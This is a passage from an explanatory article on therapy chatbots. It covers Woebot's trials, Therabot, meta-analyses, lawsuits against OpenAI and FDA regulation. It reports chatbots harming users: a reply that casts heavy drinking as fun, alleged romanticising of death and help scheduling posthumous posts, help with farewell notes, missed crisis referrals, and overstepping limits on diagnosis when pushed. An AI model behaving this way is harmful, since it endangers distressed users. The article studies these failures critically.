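They did find four replies that they considered undesirable. In three of them, all from a single session, the chatbot answered in Spanish after the user typed something in Spanish (the paper gives "bien" as an example). The paper counts these three as passes in its results but calls them "a guardrail break" in its discussion of limitations. They were harmless, but the inconsistency suggests that even the researchers weren't perfectly clear about what counted as a failure.

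The fourth is more worrying. A user said only that they felt hungover. Woebot replied that heavy drinking was a common cause and could mean "having a good time and creating memories". Many people would find this friendly, but for someone trying to stop drinking it's close to encouragement to drink. The reply passed because no guardrail prohibited it. A clinician reviewing a script would probably have crossed the line out, or at least asked who would read it.

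The perfect score therefore means that the LLM avoided four kinds of mistake, not that all of its replies were good. The people scoring it also had an interest in the result. Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed all the authors. The company keeps the data confidential, though researchers can ask for access.

The trial excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the previous 12 months. Even so, the danger classifier flagged messages from 20 of the 81 people in the generative group and 13 of the 78 in the other group. Some of these were probably false alarms like Payne's, but a company that screens its users should still expect some alarming messages.

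The LLMs were also old. Most features ran on text-davinci-003, from the generation before GPT-4, and the gratitude journal used a smaller model. Newer models follow instructions much better, so the same guardrails might work better today. But developers replace their models often and would need to test the guardrails again each time, while a script stays as the clinicians approved it unless somebody changes it.

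### What zero failures can prove

A trial with no failures can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. If each reply independently has the same probability *p* of breaking a guardrail, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. For 2,207 replies, that is about 0.14%, or one reply in 740.

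Even a low failure rate adds up for people who use a chatbot regularly, because they read many replies. If the true rate were 0.14%, someone who read 500 replies would have about an even chance of seeing at least one failure.

The replies weren't really independent either. Three of the four undesirable ones came from one user in one session, because whatever makes an LLM give one bad reply is likely to make it give another a minute later. Counting users is safer. None of the 81 people in the generative group encountered a recorded failure, so the upper bound is 3/81, or about 3.7% of users over two weeks. If such an app had 1.5 million users, as Woebot did, 3.7% would be about 55,000 people. The true figure could be far lower, and nothing in the trial suggests otherwise, but the trial was too small to rule out a figure that high.

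Clinicians can read a script to check whether it contains a diagnosis or an insult, but they need this calculation for approved lines that the chatbot sends at the wrong moment.

### General-purpose chatbots in court

Many people talk about their mental health with ChatGPT and other chatbots that have no clinical script and were not built for therapy. *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* (Spichak, 2026) cites an October 2025 survey of more than 1,800 US adults, 35% of whom said they used AI tools for this more than once a week.

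In August 2025 Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still continue a conversation that it should end.

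A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 such lawsuits in early 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newer cases, the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and helped him schedule social media posts to appear after he died. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect it from the stricter standards of product liability law.

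A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge ruled on how far the suit overlapped with the state court cases. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had played a part in the deaths.

Nobody can tell from the number of lawsuits how dangerous ChatGPT is. So many people tell it about suicidal thoughts that some would die by suicide after using it even if it had no effect on these people, or helped most of them. The chat records may still show that it gave particular people terrible replies.

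### Tests of current models

Researchers can't ethically try an untested chatbot on people in crisis, so they mostly simulate the users. In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), for example, one chatbot uses a persona developed with clinical guidance to play a person who may be suicidal, and talks to the chatbot being tested. The researchers then have the conversations judged and combine the results into a rating.

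Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest of these tests in August 2026. The test covered more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of leading models released since May 2024 and simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis. They were less likely than earlier models to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions (Fried and Mills, 2026, *AI safety gaps*). But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide, even when the user was plainly distressed.

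A chatbot that recognises distress must also refer the person to help. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (October 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to make that referral. Voss (2026) reports in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* that chatbots failed in 35% of conversations in Scale AI's DistressBench test, and that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to offer sympathy instead of a referral. A script that includes a helpline number will always give it once the chatbot's classifier has recognised the danger.

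Extra guardrails prevent some failures but leave many others. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated conversations with adolescents. Telling the chatbots to take the user's age into account cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but they still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. They also became more likely to overstep limits on diagnosis and medication when the simulated teenager pushed back. Woebot's trial relied partly on the same kind of instruction, and its users had little reason to push back during two weeks of brief exercises.

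*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a more elaborate system that detects risk, checks its own assessment and selects the safety protocol for the LLM to follow. Clinicians reviewed 662 simulated conversations and preferred how this system escalated the risky ones. The test came closer to the situation that Woebot's trial avoided, although the patients were not real.

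Simulated conversations are also much shorter than many real relationships with a chatbot. Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, a Stanford psychologist, told Spichak that guardrails "degrade over time", and that a chatbot might respond differently to a disclosure after months of conversation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) notes that many tests consist of a single message with an obvious warning sign, although risk is often clear only when several signs are considered together.

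A rules-based chatbot cannot produce some of the remaining failures. Woebot could not have written anyone a farewell note, however they asked, unless a writer had put one in the script. But a rules-based chatbot also has to recognise indirect signs of risk before it can send the right line, and Woebot missed the one about the bridge.

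## Whether the chatbots help, and what proof regulators require

Because CBT helps people, Darcy expected a chatbot that kept closely to it to help them too. Researchers have tested Woebot in several randomised trials. The first, in 2017, found that it reduced depression after two weeks. A larger one, published in October 2026, found almost no effect on depression after eight weeks.

### Woebot and the students

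Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 through social media pages for a US university community. The students said they had symptoms of depression and anxiety, but nobody diagnosed them. A computer randomly sent 34 of them a link to Woebot and the other 36 a link to a government ebook called *Depression in College Students*. The trial was unblinded, so the students knew which one they had received.

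The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. At the end of the trial the Woebot group averaged 11.1 and the ebook group 13.7, although the Woebot group had started slightly higher. The difference was statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.44. The 2.6-point gap is about half the width of a severity category such as mild or moderate.

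Woebot reduced anxiety no more than the ebook did. Among students who finished the trial, anxiety fell in both groups, either because the chatbot and the ebook both helped or because two weeks had passed.

In the Woebot group, 9% of students failed to return the final questionnaires, compared with 31% of the ebook group. This fits Darcy's view that people are more likely to stick with a conversation than a document, but the gap also makes the depression result harder to trust. The researchers estimated the missing scores from the data they had, but if the students who didn't reply were those who felt better after reading the ebook, the ebook would look less effective than it was.

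The students' expectations are another problem. Someone who has talked to a friendly chatbot for two weeks, and knows that the researchers are interested in it, may give more positive answers than someone who got a PDF. Stanford collected the symptom scores, a sensible precaution because Darcy had founded the company, but the students were still rating themselves.

### Woebot and the new mothers

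Ajayi and colleagues tested the postpartum version of Woebot on women who had given birth in the previous three months. They analysed results from 267 women, of whom 144 got the app immediately and 123 got it after eight weeks on a waiting list. Again, everyone knew which group they were in. Most of the women had few symptoms of depression, so the main depression analysis covered only the 97 whose symptoms were at least mild.

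Over eight weeks, the average depression score fell by 0.7 points on a 24-point scale among the women using Woebot and didn't change among those on the waiting list. The effect size of 0.16 was not statistically significant. Nine of the 48 women using Woebot improved by at least four points, as did nine of the 49 on the waiting list.

Anxiety barely differed between the groups. Stress improved by 1.6 points more with Woebot on a 40-point scale, a statistically significant difference. But stress was one of several exploratory measures, and when researchers test several outcomes, one can easily appear significant by chance.

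The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had planned for 450 women, but the sponsor stopped enrolment after 296 had consented, saying it wanted results sooner and the trial had already met its diversity target. A trial with 48 or 49 women in each group would detect an effect size of 0.3 only about three times in ten.

The women may also have used Woebot too little for it to work. The researchers encouraged them to open it every day, but the median user opened it on only nine of the 56 days. Among women who followed the trial's plan, the effect size rose to 0.57, though this wasn't statistically significant either after correction for multiple tests. Mothers who can keep up with an app while caring for a newborn also probably differ in other ways from those who can't.

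The women gave Woebot a median satisfaction score of 26 out of 32, but satisfaction should not be treated as evidence of recovery. The paper came out more than 15 months after the app closed.

### Therabot and its supervisors

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reported the first trial of Jacobson's Therabot. The researchers randomly assigned 106 adults to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, then remained available without prompts for another four.

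Therabot users' symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on the waiting list, for all three conditions and at four and eight weeks. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31%, and concerns about body image and weight by 19%.

These percentages compare Therabot's users with themselves at the start of the trial, so they overstate what the chatbot did. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved somewhat anyway. The comparison with the waiting list accounts for this, but can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from that of getting any attention at all.

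The gap between Therabot's 51% and Woebot's 0.7 points doesn't show that generated replies work better than written ones. Therabot's users had more serious conditions and so had more room to improve. They also used their chatbot much more, on 24 days and for about six hours on average. Generated replies may have kept them interested, as Jacobson would expect, but people seeking treatment for depression may also have more time and motivation than women with a baby under three months old.

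Jacobson told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The trial did not provide anyone with a therapist, so he was comparing his participants with patients in other studies. Heinz and colleagues recommended that future trials compare Therabot with another active treatment and with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Users sent more than 25,000 messages, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages. They made about one for every eight users, although a few users may have accounted for most of the corrections.

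The 2026 review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* calls this supervision the most rigorous among the systems it covered. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a clinical team, and a company that released the chatbot without one couldn't assume it would get the same results. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

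### What the pooled trials show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Since studies use different questionnaires, researchers first convert each result to a common scale. Hedges *g* is the difference between the average scores of the chatbot and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation of their scores and adjusted slightly for small samples. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large.

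*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies from 2020 onwards, nine of rules-based chatbots and six of chatbots that used an LLM. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 randomised trials of chatbots that used CBT. In the table, positive numbers mean symptoms improved more with the chatbot, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

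| Meta-analysis and outcome | Rules-based | LLM (Du) or AI-based (Gong) |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 studies |
| Du and colleagues, anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 studies |
| Gong and colleagues, depression | 0.59 (0.37 to 0.81), 13 trials | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.76), 14 trials |
| Gong and colleagues, anxiety | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.44), 13 trials | 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.39), 12 trials |

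The first row doesn't show that scripts work better, even though the reduction in depression is statistically significant only for rules-based chatbots. The estimate for LLM chatbots is higher, but its interval is so wide that it runs from a substantial harm to a very large benefit and includes the whole interval for rules-based chatbots.

The interval is that wide mainly because there were only three studies. With many studies, a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. With three, the method Du and colleagues used has to extend it more than four, because three results give very little information about how much such results vary. The three studies didn't contradict one another.

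To find out whether one kind of chatbot works better, researchers have to test the difference between them. Du and colleagues found that rules-based chatbots had a 0.095 smaller effect on depression than LLM chatbots, with an interval from −0.754 to 0.565. That result is compatible with a large advantage for either kind. The difference for anxiety was larger and also favoured LLMs, but it wasn't statistically significant either.

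The studies also differed in what they compared the chatbots with. Three of the five LLM studies on anxiety used care from a counsellor, doctor or nurse, while many studies of rules-based chatbots used a book or no treatment. Rules-based chatbots significantly reduced depression compared with no treatment, but not compared with self-help books, which they were meant to improve on.

Gong and colleagues included many more trials, and their estimates slightly favour rules-based chatbots instead, but the differences weren't statistically significant for depression or anxiety. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for symptoms at the end of treatment, partly because participants in most trials knew which group they were in.

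Their "AI-based" category is also much wider than LLMs, since it includes chatbots that use older kinds of machine learning. Researchers disagree on how to classify Woebot. Hang, Wu and colleagues counted it as an AI chatbot because it used AI to interpret messages, in *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (2026). Thirteen of the 15 trials in their review tested chatbots that only selected from existing replies.

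So a meta-analysis can report that "AI chatbots" reduce depression while containing almost no evidence about chatbots like ChatGPT. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) included ten trials. Only two involved generative chatbots, and the Therabot trial wasn't one of them. The researchers searched again in August 2026 and found no new trials that met their criteria.

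The cleanest test would randomly assign people to a scripted or a generative version of the same chatbot and measure their symptoms a few months later. Woebot Health's trial had this structure, but was small and lasted only two weeks. The two depression estimates from Du and colleagues differ by about 0.14. If that is the true difference, a trial would need roughly 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

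### Woebot Health's record against Darcy's standard

Darcy wanted companies to prove their claims in trials and submit them to independent review. In the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study*, she committed to "designing rigorous studies and sharing those results with the regulatory and broader community". Part of that rigour is registering a trial, which means stating publicly beforehand what the researchers will measure, so that they can't measure ten things and report only the one that improved.

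Woebot Health met this standard in its LLM trial. Campellone and colleagues posted the plan in July 2023, 11 weeks before the first participant joined. The 2017 trial was not publicly registered. Fitzpatrick and colleagues wrote that it was exempt because the students were a nonclinical population, though nearly half scored as moderately severe or severe for depression. The company also deserves some credit for the postpartum paper, in which several of its staff helped report a disappointing result in detail.

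Independent review is the thinnest part of the record. In 2021 the FDA gave Woebot Health a Breakthrough Device designation for WB001, its treatment for postpartum depression, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation offers a company closer contact with the agency and faster review of a device that might treat a serious condition better than existing options. Despite the name, the company still has to show that the device is safe and effective before the FDA will authorise it.

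The FDA had not authorised any version of Woebot by the time the app closed, four years after the designation. DiMe's case study carries a notice that the agency had not evaluated Woebot's products for adults, adolescents or mothers. The case study also repeats the company's claim of a human-level bond with users, which an independent reviewer would probably have questioned.

### Why the app closed

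Darcy blamed the closure on the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements, which she told Aguilar was already a problem before the company began working out how to add generative AI. Even if written replies are safer, Woebot Health still couldn't afford the evidence the FDA required.

LLMs then made the regulatory problem worse. The FDA had no established route for authorising an LLM that treats patients. Woebot Health could seek authorisation for a scripted chatbot that was starting to look dated, or spend money developing a generative one without knowing what evidence the FDA would require. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) reports Darcy's view that AI is moving faster than the agency can regulate it. Meanwhile, people could talk to ChatGPT about their depression without OpenAI having to prove that it was an effective treatment.

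Darcy plans to build her next product outside the FDA's review. Woebot had also been available to the public for years without authorisation, so this is less of a change than it may seem. But the plan conflicts with her reason for wanting regulation, which is that ordinary users can't tell which apps are any good. Calling an app a wellness product doesn't help them tell, and people with depression will use it too. Darcy could still meet much of her standard by registering trials of the new product and publishing the results, neither of which requires the FDA's permission.

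### What the FDA has considered and cleared

In November 2025, four months after Woebot closed, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about the kind of product for which Darcy had found no regulatory route. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) describes the hypothetical case the committee discussed, a prescription chatbot that uses an LLM to treat adults with major depression. The committee made recommendations on the evidence a company should provide before sale, monitoring after sale, labelling, and how the chatbot should fit into a patient's other care. The FDA doesn't have to follow these recommendations, and they aren't yet rules that a company can design a trial around.

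Therabot is the closest real product to the hypothetical one, but much work remains after its trial. People with major depression were only one of the trial's three groups, and staff watched the conversations throughout. Monitoring after sale would be especially important for a generative chatbot because developers often replace the underlying model.

The following month, the FDA cleared a diabetes app from UpDoc, a company that describes it as the first cleared medical software with an LLM that talks to patients. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that patients speak or type to the app, which guides them through adjusting their insulin under a plan set by their own doctor. The LLM handles the conversation, but fixed rules calculate the dose. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators.

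When Steptoe wrote about the clearance in 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, none of them for mental health.

UpDoc's design is a compromise between Darcy's approach and Jacobson's, and a therapy chatbot could borrow some of it. Fixed rules could choose the exercise, keep its steps in order and decide when to show a helpline, while an LLM guided the user through the exercise. The split suits UpDoc better, because insulin works the same way however the app phrases the instruction, so fixed rules can control the dangerous part and the LLM can handle the wording. In CBT, the wording is a large part of the treatment. Even if fixed rules made sure that a user reached the step where they question a thought, the LLM could still answer the question for them.
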